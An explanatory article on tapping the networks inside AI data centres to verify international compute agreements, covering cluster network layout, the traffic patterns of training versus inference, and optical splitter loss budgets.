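# Network Monitoring Between AI Chips: What an Inspector Can Learn from a Cluster's Traffic

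## Why inspectors would watch the network, and how chips in a cluster are connected

Network monitoring between AI chips is a proposed way to check what an AI data centre is doing by examining the data that its chips exchange. The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large AI model runs on dozens to thousands of these chips at once, and they constantly pass data to one another over cables. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that someone else can examine it. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for international agreements on AI, but a national regulator could use the same equipment. So far they have produced designs, cost estimates and small prototypes.

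### What an inspector needs to find out

Suppose that several states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size, but leave everyone free to use existing models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine this case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly because the amount of computation used in training is sometimes treated as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. The states would have to verify that data centres they already know about are not carrying out a large training run.

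Training produces a model. Software feeds the model large amounts of data, measures how far off its predictions are, and works out how each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) should change to reduce the error. These proposed changes make up the gradient. The software adjusts the weights and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged.

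The same chips can train AI models or run them for users. Meta (2026) describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs that may be doing either, with the network critical to performance in both cases. An inspector therefore can't tell whether the owner is keeping to the agreement by counting the chips or photographing the building.

The operator runs the data centre and has to show that it complies with the rules, and the inspector checks whether it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls them the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security. The operator can be a company or a government, and the inspector can be a government body or a third party. Neither trusts the other. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* makes the worst-case assumption that the operator is a state colluding with all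 its companies to break the rules in secret, and that the inspector is another such coalition that would like to use the inspection to steal the operator's models.

The check starts from a declaration, the operator's statement of which models, data and code ran on which chips and when. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues it would include model weights, training data and code, all highly valuable secrets, so the operator would submit it through technology that lets the inspector test the material without reading it. An inspector watching the network can then ask three different things:

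- **Type of work.** Is the cluster training a model or running one?
- **Accuracy.** Is the work in the declaration the work that ran?
- **Completeness.** Did the cluster also do work that the operator left out?

An operator can give an accurate but incomplete account, for instance by truthfully describing what nine tenths of the chips did and leaving out the rest.

The type of work is the easiest of the three to establish, since the volume and timing of the traffic may be enough. That could help a lot in verifying a rule that simply forbids large training runs at a given site. It helps much less with finer rules that Cankaya says states might want, such as deploying only approved models, or banning the use of AI for fraud and covert influence campaigns. Knowing that a cluster is running inference doesn't show which model it is running or for what purpose. Baker and colleagues likewise treat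 workload classification as a supplement, too coarse to verify rules about particular kinds of training or deployment. Checking accuracy and completeness usually requires the content of the traffic as well as its volume, so most tap proposals involve capturing some of that content.

A tap can do little to help with two other tasks in Baker and colleagues' framework: judging whether honestly declared work obeys the rules, and finding data centres that the operator never disclosed. A determined violator would exploit whichever task the inspector does worst, so perfect taps in every known data centre would achieve little if a large hidden one were easy to build.

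### Why one model occupies many chips

The largest model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. Each GPU in Meta's cluster had 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone takes eleven GPUs. Training needs additional memory for the gradients, the training algorithm's records and intermediate results.

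Time is the tighter constraint. The training budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and in the main configuration each GPU performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, training would take about 3,000 years on one GPU and about 67 days on 16,384 GPUs, if nothing breaks.

Engineers divide the work in several ways and usually combine them.

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the training examples. After each step the groups combine their gradients, so that all copies stay identical. The classic operation for this is the all-reduce, an exchange after which every participating chip holds the sum of all the chips' values.
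- **Tensor parallelism** splits the calculations inside a single layer of the model across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results at layer after layer.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives successive layers to different chips, and each chip passes its results on to the next, as on an assembly line.
- **Expert parallelism** suits models built as a "mixture of experts". As *How DeepSeek Did It* explains, such a model contains groups of smaller networks, the experts, and a routing module that picks which of them handle a given input. With the experts on different chips, data has to travel to the chosen ones and back.

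Meta's main configuration for the 405-billion-weight model used eight-way tensor parallelism, sixteen-way pipeline parallelism and 128-way data parallelism, which multiply to 16,384. One copy of the model therefore occupied 128 GPUs, and 128 copies trained side by side. (A later phase with very long texts also divided each text among chips, with fewer copies.)

Inference uses most of these methods too. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system that serves a large DeepSeek model from 96 GPUs in twelve servers. So an inspector who sees dozens of chips exchanging data at high speed learns very little about whether they are training.

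Traffic between copies of a model can help distinguish training from inference. Copies in training must repeatedly combine their gradients, while copies answering different users don't need to exchange anything. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) proposes using this difference to cap the data rate between groups of chips at a level that allows inference but prevents ordinary large-scale training. This method measures only how much data flows, while a tap can also capture the data itself. Both require measuring in the right place, because traffic between copies and traffic within a copy may run over different cables.

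### The four networks of a cluster

Meta's Llama 3 cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, and the training run used up to 16,000 of them. Its layout shows where each kind of traffic goes.

The **scale-up network** consists of the very fast links between neighbouring chips. In Meta's cluster, NVLink, a proprietary NVIDIA technology, joined the eight GPUs inside each server. Tensor parallelism needs the most bandwidth and the least delay, so Meta kept it within the server. A tap outside the server would miss that traffic.

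The **scale-out network** joins the servers, here at 400 gigabits per second per link. Two servers shared a rack and a switch. Further switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in the same building made up the cluster. Meta built less capacity between pods than within them, so it arranged the job to send as little as possible across them. The outermost level of parallelism was data parallelism, which tolerates delay best. The job's 16,384 GPUs did not fit into five pods, so some of the exchange between copies of the model had to travel from pod to pod. An inspector tapping only those links could still have caught traffic from the training run, but would have missed nearly everything that happened inside a single copy.

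The cables also differ. Meta (2024) describes its training networks as using copper between the GPU servers and the switch in their rack, and optical fibre from there upwards. An inspector can copy the light in a fibre far more easily than the electrical signal in a fast copper link.

The **storage network** carries training data to the chips and carries checkpoints (saved snapshots of the model's state) back to disk. Meta runs this traffic over a front-end network, separate from the back-end network that joins the GPUs. For Llama 3, the front-end network connected to 7,500 storage servers holding 240 petabytes, and checkpoints arrived in bursts heavy enough to saturate the storage system briefly. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says that a tap on the storage network would show which datasets the chips read and which models they load or save.

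The **external links** connect the data centre with the outside world. They carry users' prompts and the answers to them, administrators' logins, and diagnostic data. In NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for cloud providers, this traffic passes through a small "edge cluster" with firewalls. The volume is modest compared with what moves between the chips, but it includes the instructions people gave and the results they received. If the facility has no other connection, everything its operators send in from outside has to cross these few cables.

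The technical literature often sorts the four into "north-south" and "east-west" traffic, but sources define these labels differently. Cankaya uses north-south for traffic between the data centre and the outside world and counts storage as east-west. NVIDIA uses north/south for the whole front-end network, which mainly carries storage traffic. In some data centres, the networks are not physically separate, and storage and ordinary management traffic share switches. NVIDIA's design adds a slow, separate network for configuring the equipment. That network is still a path to the machines, and Cankaya's rule is that every path the inspector cares about needs at least one tap.

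The boundaries also move with each generation of hardware, so inspectors would need to decide where to put the taps for each cluster. In NVIDIA's newer design, NVLink joins 72 GPUs in a rack, compared with eight in each of Meta's servers, and a pod holds up to 1,152. Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 chips. Cankaya points out that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one such pod without sending traffic over the tapped links between pods, which would leave the inspector dependent on the storage network and the external links. By contrast, Meta is working on "scale-across" networking, in which a single job spans buildings thousands of kilometres apart and the traffic of a training run would leave the site.

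### Taps among the other ways to verify

Taps are one of six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, each of which could in principle, if fully built, verify compliance on its own:

1. security features inside the AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
2. network taps, with analysis of what they capture;
3. analogue sensors, which measure such things as power draw, combined with re-running samples of the declared work;
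4. programmes for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

Taps alone address accuracy and completeness only at known data centres. To build a full layer from taps, Baker and colleagues add other measures, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can assemble a hidden cluster.

In the first layer, a chip logs its own activity. This gives the inspector the most direct view of the code and data the chip handles, with nothing to infer, but the inspector has to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Lone researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' security features more than once. The inspector may also distrust the firm that designed or made the chip, an obvious difficulty between the United States and China. And many hardware flaws can't be fixed once the chip has left the factory.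 Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A separate device avoids much of this. Its makers can keep it simple and design it for security alone, both sides can examine it, and technicians can fit it to a cluster that is already running. Cankaya makes fitting it to existing clusters a requirement. New AI hardware takes years to arrive, whereas a verification system might have to be in place within weeks or months of a political decision. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, but that others would first need major investment in new infrastructure. Existing hardware seems to be enough for only some uses of taps. Commercial products already copy traffic on some optical links, but according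 to Baker and colleagues, reaching all the communication between chips would mean redesigning or modifying the hardware around them.

Monitoring from outside the chip is less precise because the inspector has to reconstruct what the chips did from what they exchanged. Baker and colleagues consider this problem unsolved in its general form. The inspector also cannot use encrypted traffic without the operator's keys. Baker and colleagues expect off-chip methods to fit best where an agreement can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That probably means the early years of an agreement, since better algorithms and more plentiful chips would let a violator do more with the same share.

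## The traffic that training and inference produce

The traffic inside an AI cluster depends almost entirely on the size of the model and how engineers have divided it among the chips. Someone who knows both can calculate how many bytes each chip will send, to which other chips, and roughly when. Meta's 2024 training run for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model is old, but it is still a good example to calculate with because few developers publish the details. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that technical reports on leading models often omit how the developers split the work and laid out the network.

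### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer transforms in turn. The Llama 3 model has 126 layers, and its list has 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each.

A training step begins when the chips read text over the storage network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a batch of about 16 million tokens per step. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 66 megabytes for the whole cluster, far less than the traffic that follows. Each of the 128 copies of the model takes 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens and feeds them in one at a time. The activations of one sequence occupy 268 megabytes.

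The model then makes its predictions in the forward pass. The eight chips of a server split each layer between them through tensor parallelism, so they have to combine their partial results twice per layer. They do this once for the attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and once for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The next calculation needs the combined result, so any delay in the exchange holds up the whole server.

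Pipeline parallelism then moves the activations from server to server. Each chip handled about eight nonconsecutive layers. Meta interleaved the layers, so a sequence passed through all 16 pipeline stages about eight times (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*). This reduces the time chips spend waiting for work, but it also makes activations cross the scale-out network after almost every layer.

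After the last layer, the software works back through the layers to compute the gradient. During this backward pass, the chips repeat the tensor and pipeline exchanges in the opposite direction.

Up to this point, the copies of the model have exchanged nothing with each other. After finishing its 16 sequences, each copy holds its own gradient, and the 128 copies must add their gradients together before any weight can change. Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) describes how, for very large jobs, the company keeps tensor traffic within a rack and pipeline traffic within a zone of the network, and lets only data-parallel traffic flow between buildings.

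Mixture-of-experts models also send activations to the chosen experts and back. On each trip, every chip may send different data to every other chip, a pattern engineers call an all-to-all. The backward pass repeats both trips because gradients must pass back through the same experts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured the four exchanges in a small model with 1.3 billion weights. The return trip was the mirror image of the outward one, and the two backward exchanges had the same patterns as the two forward ones. An observer who has seen the first exchange can therefore predict the other three. The first is harder to predict because it depends on the text, but the traffic became more even over the first 500 steps as the model learned to spread work among its experts.

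### The cost of combining gradients

Suppose that N chips each hold a gradient of M bytes and that all of them need the sum. If every chip simply sent its gradient to all the others, each would send (N − 1) × M bytes. With 128 copies, that is 127 times the size of the gradient. The usual method for large gradients, the ring all-reduce, gets the cost down to less than twice the size of the gradient:

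1. The software arranges the chips in a ring, and each chip cuts its gradient into N equal chunks of M/N bytes.
2. In the **reduce-scatter** phase, every chip sends one chunk to its right-hand neighbour and adds the chunk arriving from the left to its own version of the same chunk. In the next round it passes on the chunk it has just added to. After N − 1 rounds, each chip holds one chunk that contains the sum over all N chips.
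3. In the **all-gather** phase, the finished chunks travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, with no more adding. At the end every chip has all of them.

Each chip has then sent 2(N − 1) chunks of M/N bytes, so the total is

**bytes sent per chip = 2(N − 1)/N × M**

With four chips, each chip sends 1.5 times the size of the gradient, and with 128 it sends 1.98 times, but the multiple never reaches 2. An inspector who measures one chip's synchronisation traffic can therefore estimate how large a piece of the model that chip is training, but learns almost nothing about how many copies are taking part.

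Avesani and colleagues recorded the traffic of a small cluster in which up to seven GPUs trained a model the size of GPT-2 over slow 10-gigabit links. The all-reduce took 170 milliseconds with two GPUs, 250 with four and 340 with seven. From two GPUs to four, the time grew by a factor of 1.47, close to the 1.5 that the formula predicts. From two to seven it doubled, while the formula predicts a factor of 1.71. Delays that the formula leaves out, such as waiting for the slowest chip, probably explain the extra time with seven GPUs.

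One alternative, the tree all-reduce, passes sums up a branching hierarchy and the result back down. It moves the same total number of bytes as a ring but spreads them unevenly among the chips. For 128 chips, it needs about 14 rounds, while a ring needs 254. Communication software therefore tends to use trees for small messages, where the fixed delay of each round takes up most of the time, and rings for large ones.

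Large training runs usually separate the two phases of the ring. After a plain all-reduce, every chip holds the whole summed gradient and performs the same update, which wastes memory. In the sharded form, each chip keeps only the finished chunk it holds after the reduce-scatter and updates only the matching 1/N of the weights. The all-gather then distributes updated weights instead of gradients. The traffic volume stays the same if both phases use equally precise numbers, but a sample from the all-gather now contains part of the model, which the operator will want to protect.

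A more aggressive version also splits up the stored weights and collects them before each forward pass and again before each backward pass. This takes three half all-reduces instead of two, or 1.5 times the traffic. Chu and colleagues report that Meta decided against it for Llama 3, partly because the extra traffic would have slowed the pipeline transfers.

### The Llama 3 run in numbers

One copy of the model occupied 128 chips, so each chip was responsible for 405 billion / 128, or about 3.16 billion weights. At two bytes per value, their gradient takes up 6.3 gigabytes. With 128 copies, the formula implies that each chip sends 12.6 gigabytes per step.

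Meta sent more than this because it summed the gradients in four-byte values, to limit the rounding error that builds up when adding many numbers. It used two-byte values for the weights. The reduce-scatter therefore transferred 12.6 gigabytes and the all-gather 6.3, about 18.8 gigabytes in total.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A step with 405 billion weights and 16.8 million tokens therefore takes 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16,384 chips running at 400 trillion operations per second each complete in about 6.2 seconds. Over that time, each chip sent gradient and weight data at an average of 24 gigabits per second. The average would have been 16 gigabits per second if all values had been two bytes. In either case, the chip's 400-gigabit link could have sent the data in less than 0.4 seconds of each step at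 full speed.

The average also depends on how much work each copy does between synchronisations. Meta ran an earlier stage on 8,192 chips with half as many copies and the same total batch. Each chip still sent about 18.8 gigabytes per step, but a step took almost twice as long, so the average fell to 13 gigabits per second. Low-communication training methods reduce the average much further by having each copy do more work between synchronisations.

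The traffic from the other exchanges can be calculated in the same way. In tensor parallelism, eight chips perform the equivalent of four all-reduces on 268 megabytes for every layer and every sequence. The pipeline estimate below assumes that each chip sends only its own eighth of the activations.

| Traffic | Network | Sent per chip per step | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Scale-up (NVLink) | about 240 GB | about 300 Gb/s |
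| Data parallelism | Scale-out | about 19 GB | about 24 Gb/s |
| Pipeline parallelism | Scale-out | about 9 GB | about 11 Gb/s |

About nine tenths of the bytes never left the server. Taps on the whole scale-out network could have captured the remaining tenth, which includes all the synchronisation between copies of the model. The pipeline figure is a calculation, but it is consistent with what Chu and colleagues state, that data-parallel and pipeline traffic were similar in volume.

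These proportions vary widely between runs. Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the bytes in their tests, on models of 39 to 145 billion weights. Most of their experiments used only two copies of the model, and their software repeated part of the forward pass to save memory, which adds tensor traffic. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a paper on reducing congestion in shared clusters, counts only traffic that enters the data centre network. It reports 7.5 times as much data-parallel traffic as pipeline traffic for a Llama model, and 29.4 times as much for a GPT model. Data-parallel synchronisation is therefore often the largest part of the traffic on links outside the server, even though it is a small part of all the traffic in a training run.

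### Rhythm and regularity

Training repeats the same step for weeks, with the same exchanges between the same chips each time. Li and colleagues plotted which chips exchanged data in a 64-GPU run. Tensor and data parallelism appeared as compact groups, and pipeline parallelism as two diagonal lines, one for each direction. Dividing the same model differently changed the pattern, but they could predict the new pattern correctly without running the job. Their formulas also predicted computing and communication times with about 95% accuracy for eight models. So an operator who declares a model's dimensions and how the work is divided has, in effect, declared how much traffic each link should carry.

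Traffic repeats in larger systems too. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) finds 65,870 episodes in the trace of a real 256-GPU training run in which several transfers competed for the same links, but only 1,488 distinct patterns among them. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) points out that traffic in ordinary cloud data centres, by contrast, may be predictable in bulk but is random in detail.

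Within a step, a chip alternates between computing and sending. Li and colleagues watched one GPU during training of a 145-billion-weight model and saw a regular on-off pattern, with one block of communication for each forward and each backward pass of a small batch. During a burst, the data rate can approach the link's capacity, while the average over the step stays far below it. A meter that reported only one average per minute would combine about ten Llama 3 steps and hide this pattern.

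The share of time spent on communication varies between jobs. A company that worked with Li and colleagues supplied data on five production models it had trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of each step for one model and up to 55% for another. The timing of the traffic varies too. Meta overlapped most of its synchronisation with computation, which spreads the traffic over more of the step instead of concentrating it in a burst followed by silence. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* suggests staggering the synchronisation of different pipeline stages so that the network needs less peak capacity. Engineers therefore have ordinary reasons to smooth out the traffic patterns an inspector might look for.

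Training also sends checkpoints over the storage network, but less often. During the Llama 3 run, each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes of its state at a time, so that the job could resume after a failure. The storage system could sustain 2 terabytes per second and peak at 7. DeepSeek's storage traffic was similarly uneven, averaging about 3 gigabytes per second with peaks of about 40, according to the company's published figures, which Cankaya uses for a cost estimate. A large transfer from storage to the chips is little evidence of training, because an inference system also loads a full set of weights when it starts. However, an inference system has no newly trained weights to write back to storage.

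### The same exchanges in inference

Inference uses only forward passes and has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through every layer.

When a model processes a prompt, the chips that share a layer combine their partial results just as they do in training. If eight chips processed a prompt of 8,192 tokens with the Llama 3 model, each exchange would involve 268 megabytes of activations, the same amount as for a training sequence of that length. An inspector who saw only a few seconds of this traffic would have trouble telling it from the forward pass of a training step.

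Token generation instead produces a dense stream of small messages, for which a tree works better than a ring. Each exchange carries 33 kilobytes for each user's new token, so a batch of 64 users would need exchanges of only about 2 megabytes. Each layer still needs two exchanges, which makes 252 per pass through the model, and a pass typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds.

Running inference across many servers adds further exchanges between chips. Meta (2025) describes serving systems that combine tensor and expert parallelism with context parallelism, which divides a single long text among groups of chips that then exchange intermediate results. On 16 servers of eight chips each, the 405-billion-weight model processed a 128,000-token prompt in 3.8 seconds, so a single user's request can occupy 128 chips.

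In mixture-of-experts models, inference uses the same all-to-all exchanges as training, but only two per expert layer, because it lacks the two that training adds in the backward pass. In principle, an inspector could use this difference to tell inference from training, but would need to see enough individual exchanges to notice that the pattern never repeats as it would in a backward pass.

### Moving the KV cache

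When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, keys and values, which later tokens refer back to. The system stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size as

**bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number**

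Here the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel parts of the attention calculation. A 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so its cache for a text of about 4,000 tokens is 1.3 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, stores the keys and values in compressed form and needs only 0.27 gigabytes.

The cache matters for network monitoring because many operators now process prompts and generate tokens on separate machines, so every request's cache has to travel from one group of machines to the other. Prompt processing is limited mainly by arithmetic speed and token generation by memory speed, so different numbers or kinds of chips suit each. According to *ARK* (2026), this separation is common practice, for instance in the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot. A transfer of 1.3 gigabytes takes 26 milliseconds at 400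 gigabits per second. *ARK* uses an average of 1.6 gigabytes, enough to fill a 100-gigabit-per-second link for at least 128 milliseconds.

Researchers disagree about how heavy a burden this is. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculates that existing data centre networks can handle the traffic, since each request needs only one transfer and the chips can send the cache layer by layer while still processing the prompt. Production data from 2026 suggest a heavier burden. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a week of one application in a trace from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. In the median hour, the average transfer took 1.10 times as long as processing the prompt. AI agents make this worse because they may add a short tool result to a very long conversation, so the chips have few new tokens to process but must move the whole cache.

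Average volume on the scale-out network is an unreliable sign of training when the operator runs prompts and token generation on separate machines, because by a rough estimate inference can produce nearly as much traffic per chip. By the formula above, Meta's 128,000-token prompt would produce a cache of about 67 gigabytes. Sending it to other machines within the same 3.8 seconds would take about 140 gigabits per second, or 1.1 per chip, compared with 24 per chip for synchronisation in the training run. The 70-billion-weight model needs far less arithmetic per token but stores nearly two thirds as much cache, so chips that processed its prompts at 400 trillion operations per second would each produce about 7.5 gigabits of cache per second. If only a twentieth of an agent's conversation were new, the larger model's 1.1 gigabits per second per chip could rise to about 22.

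An inspector can learn more from the direction and timing of the transfers. In a ring all-reduce, each chip sends as much as it receives, and its neighbours stay the same. A cache transfer goes one way, from a machine that processes prompts to one that generates tokens. Systems in use today choose the receiving machine by how busy it is, so the pairs keep changing. The volume varies with users' requests. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) notes that the number and mix of requests fluctuate continuously in production, as does the share of each prompt that is already cached.

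### What inference sends to the outside world

Far less data leaves the building. Cankaya estimates the traffic for a unit of 256 chips, in 32 servers of eight, that serves a DeepSeek-style model. DeepSeek reports that a server processing prompts takes in about 73,700 tokens per second, and a server generating output produces about 14,800. Cankaya assigns 6 servers to prompts and 26 to generation, which is roughly DeepSeek's ratio, so the unit produces 385,000 output tokens per second.

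Each token leaves in a block of structured text that includes an identifier, a time stamp and the name of the model. In one common format, the word "Hello" takes 228 characters. Cankaya rounds this up to 250 bytes per token, which at 385,000 tokens per second comes to 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. Nearly all of this is text added around the tokens, since at four characters per token the answers alone would need only about 12 megabits per second. The incoming prompts would need about 14.

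This estimate covers only text. Images, video, file uploads and monitoring data would add to it. Even so, training sends out far more data. A group of 256 chips in the Llama 3 run would have held two copies of the model. If the two were neighbours in the ring, only one of them would have passed data out of the group, but its 128 chips would still have sent out about 3,100 gigabits per second in total, some 4,000 times as much as the serving unit. Even if the serving unit's true external traffic were a hundred times Cankaya's figure, the ratio would still be about 40.

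Proposals to cap the data rate between groups of chips rely on this gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips. The cap works only if the whole serving system fits inside one group. If one group processed prompts and another generated tokens, the KV cache would have to cross the boundary between them. In Meta's example, that transfer runs at 140 gigabits per second, about 180 times the rate at which Cankaya's unit sends data to its users.

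### Features by workload

The table below lists features that a traffic classifier could use. The training column describes conventional large-scale training. Low-communication methods and reinforcement learning make several of the table's distinctions less clear.

| Feature | Training | Inference | Can inference share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume on the scale-out network | High; about 35 Gb/s per chip on average in the Llama 3 example | From very little to tens of Gb/s per chip, depending on KV cache transfers | Yes, in some systems |
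| All-reduce within a copy of the model | About four per layer for each small batch, in both directions | Two per layer; large for prompts, small for token generation | Yes |
| All-to-all between experts | Four per expert layer | Two per expert layer | Yes, but without the backward pair |
| Synchronisation between copies | Every step, in proportion to the size of the model | None needed | Not in ordinary serving |
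| Rhythm | The same sequence of bursts every few seconds, for weeks | Follows users' requests; token generation adds rapid small pulses | Partly; large batches of similar requests could look regular |
| Symmetry | Chips in a ring send as much as they receive | KV cache flows one way | Partly; the all-reduce within a copy can be just as symmetric |
| Who talks to whom | Fixed groups and neighbours throughout the run | Fixed within a copy; changing pairs for KV cache | Partly |
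| Checkpoint writes | Repeated large bursts from chips to storage | None; the chips read weights when the system starts | No, though inference shares the large reads |

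## How a link can be tapped, and which links cannot

Someone has to copy the traffic before an inspector can look for these features. A simple glass component can do this on the optical links between pods, but copying traffic on the copper links inside a rack would require new hardware from the companies that make the networking chips.

### Splitting the light

A transceiver at each end of an optical link converts electrical signals into light and back. In one common type of 400-gigabit link, DR4, four lasers each send 100 gigabits per second down a separate fibre. The light in each fibre switches among four brightness levels about 53 billion times a second, and each level stands for two bits.

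A passive optical splitter copies this light without any electronics:

1. The light enters a short section in which the manufacturer has fused two fibres together.
2. A fixed share of it, for instance 10%, leaks into the second fibre, which leads to the inspector's monitor.
3. The other 90% continues to the normal receiver.

Both outputs of the splitter carry the same pattern of bright and dim light as the original, so the monitor gets every bit. The splitter needs no power and adds practically no delay. Each splitter copies one fibre, so a DR4 link needs eight, four in each direction.

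The price is lost light. Engineers measure this in decibels (dB), because the losses of successive parts then simply add up. If a fraction f of the light gets through,

**loss in decibels = −10 × log₁₀(f)**

With a 90/10 split, the live link loses 0.46 dB and the monitor's copy is 10 dB weaker than the original. Cankaya allows another 0.2 dB for light lost in a good splitter and 0.1 dB for the two joints that connect it.

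| Split (live/monitor) | Loss on the live link | Loss on the way to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.3 dB | 3.3 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.8 dB | 10.3 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.5 dB | 13.3 dB |

Commercial specifications are similar or somewhat worse. For a 90/10 split on single-mode fibre, Net Optics' *Fiber Taps User Manual* gives a maximum loss of 0.8 dB on the live link and 12.0 dB to the monitor. Precision OT's *Test Access Point Datasheet 5.0* gives 1.2 and 11.6 dB.

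### How much loss a link can bear

Single-mode fibre has a core so narrow that light can take only one path through it, which keeps the signal clean over long distances. A 2015 proposal to the standards body IEEE, for the type of link that became DR4, allowed a loss of 3 dB, or half the light, over 500 metres. The combined losses from the fibre, connectors and any tap have to stay within that limit.

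Cankaya's figures put the loss at 0.2 dB for 500 metres of fibre and 0.35 dB for each connection. NVIDIA's reference design has four connections because the cable passes through two patch panels. The total loss is therefore 1.6 dB, which leaves a margin of 1.4 dB. A 90/10 splitter would reduce the margin to about 0.6 dB, and a 95/5 splitter would reduce it to 0.9 dB. With a direct cable and only two connections, the margin would be 1.3 dB with the 90/10 splitter and 1.6 dB with the 95/5 splitter.

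Cankaya concludes that both splits are feasible on single-mode links with either kind of cabling, but treats a remaining budget below 1.5 dB as marginal. Three of these four cases fall below that at the full 500 metres. Reflections from connectors can reduce the remaining budget further. For the next generation of these links, Issenhuth, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *802.3dj D3.0 Comment Resolution*, keep the 3 dB budget but note that reflections may cut it by up to 0.5 dB. With the full 0.5 dB cut, a link with four connections and a 90/10 splitter would have almost nothing left, and with Precision OT's maximum loss it would be over budget.

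*Optical Network Tapping*, a guide from the cabling company Siemon, describes the 50/50 split as the most common today on links between switches. On a DR4 link, a 50/50 splitter alone would exceed the entire loss budget.

Transceivers with a larger loss budget would make tapping easier. *400GBASE-DR4-2 Baseline Proposal* (Welch, 2022) describes a version of the same link for distances up to 2 kilometres, with a loss budget of 4 dB. On a link of 500 metres or less, the additional 1 dB would more than cover the loss from a 90/10 splitter.

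Even if a tap fits the budget, some links in a large cluster will have less margin than the standard assumes. Cankaya cites Meta's monitoring of its optical links, in which the received power varied by several decibels. Lasers also weaken with age. A further 0.5 dB of loss would make some of the weakest links fail, and a brief interruption on one link can delay a training job that spans thousands of chips. Cankaya therefore prefers the 95/5 split for the live link, although it halves the light that reaches the monitor.

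### Why multimode links leave almost no margin

Many shorter links use multimode fibre, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. Light takes many paths of different lengths through the core, so the flashes blur together with distance. The loss budget is also much smaller. A proposal to the IEEE (2021) for multimode links at 100 gigabits per second per lane allowed 1.8 dB over 100 metres.

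The fibre would use 0.3 dB of the allowed loss and four connections another 1.4 dB, which leaves 0.1 dB, too little for any splitter. With a direct cable and two connections, a 95/5 splitter would leave about 0.3 dB, and a 90/10 splitter practically nothing. Cankaya likewise considers multimode taps feasible only with a 95/5 split and direct cabling. The monitor would then receive a very faint copy of the signal, and Cankaya knows of no amplifier suitable for such fast signals at the wavelength that multimode links use.

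Multimode taps exist for slower networks with larger loss budgets. In a worked example, Siemon calculates a total loss of 3.2 dB on the live side of a 100-metre multimode link with a 70/30 splitter, nearly twice what the 2021 proposal allows.

This problem may shrink as operators replace the fibre for their own reasons. Cankaya reports an industry shift towards single-mode fibre at every level of the network. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, ordinary high-grade multimode fibre reaches only 30 metres, or 50 metres if its quality is well above the minimum, according to specifications examined in *Analysis of OM3 and OM4 Reaches at 200G* (Chen and Ferretti, 2026). IEEE work on those multimode links (2026) still sets aside 1.5 dB for connectors, so it leaves no extra room for a splitter.

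Where multimode links remain, the operator could convert one layer of the network to single-mode fibre and transceivers. The alternative is an active tap, which receives the light, copies the data electronically and retransmits it with its own laser. This avoids the loss problem but adds delay, and if the tap fails, so does the link.

### The monitor's weak copy

Optical power is usually given in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt. A typical DR4 laser emits between 0 and +3 dBm, or one to two milliwatts. After a 90/10 split, the monitor receives between −10 and −7 dBm, not counting the smaller losses.

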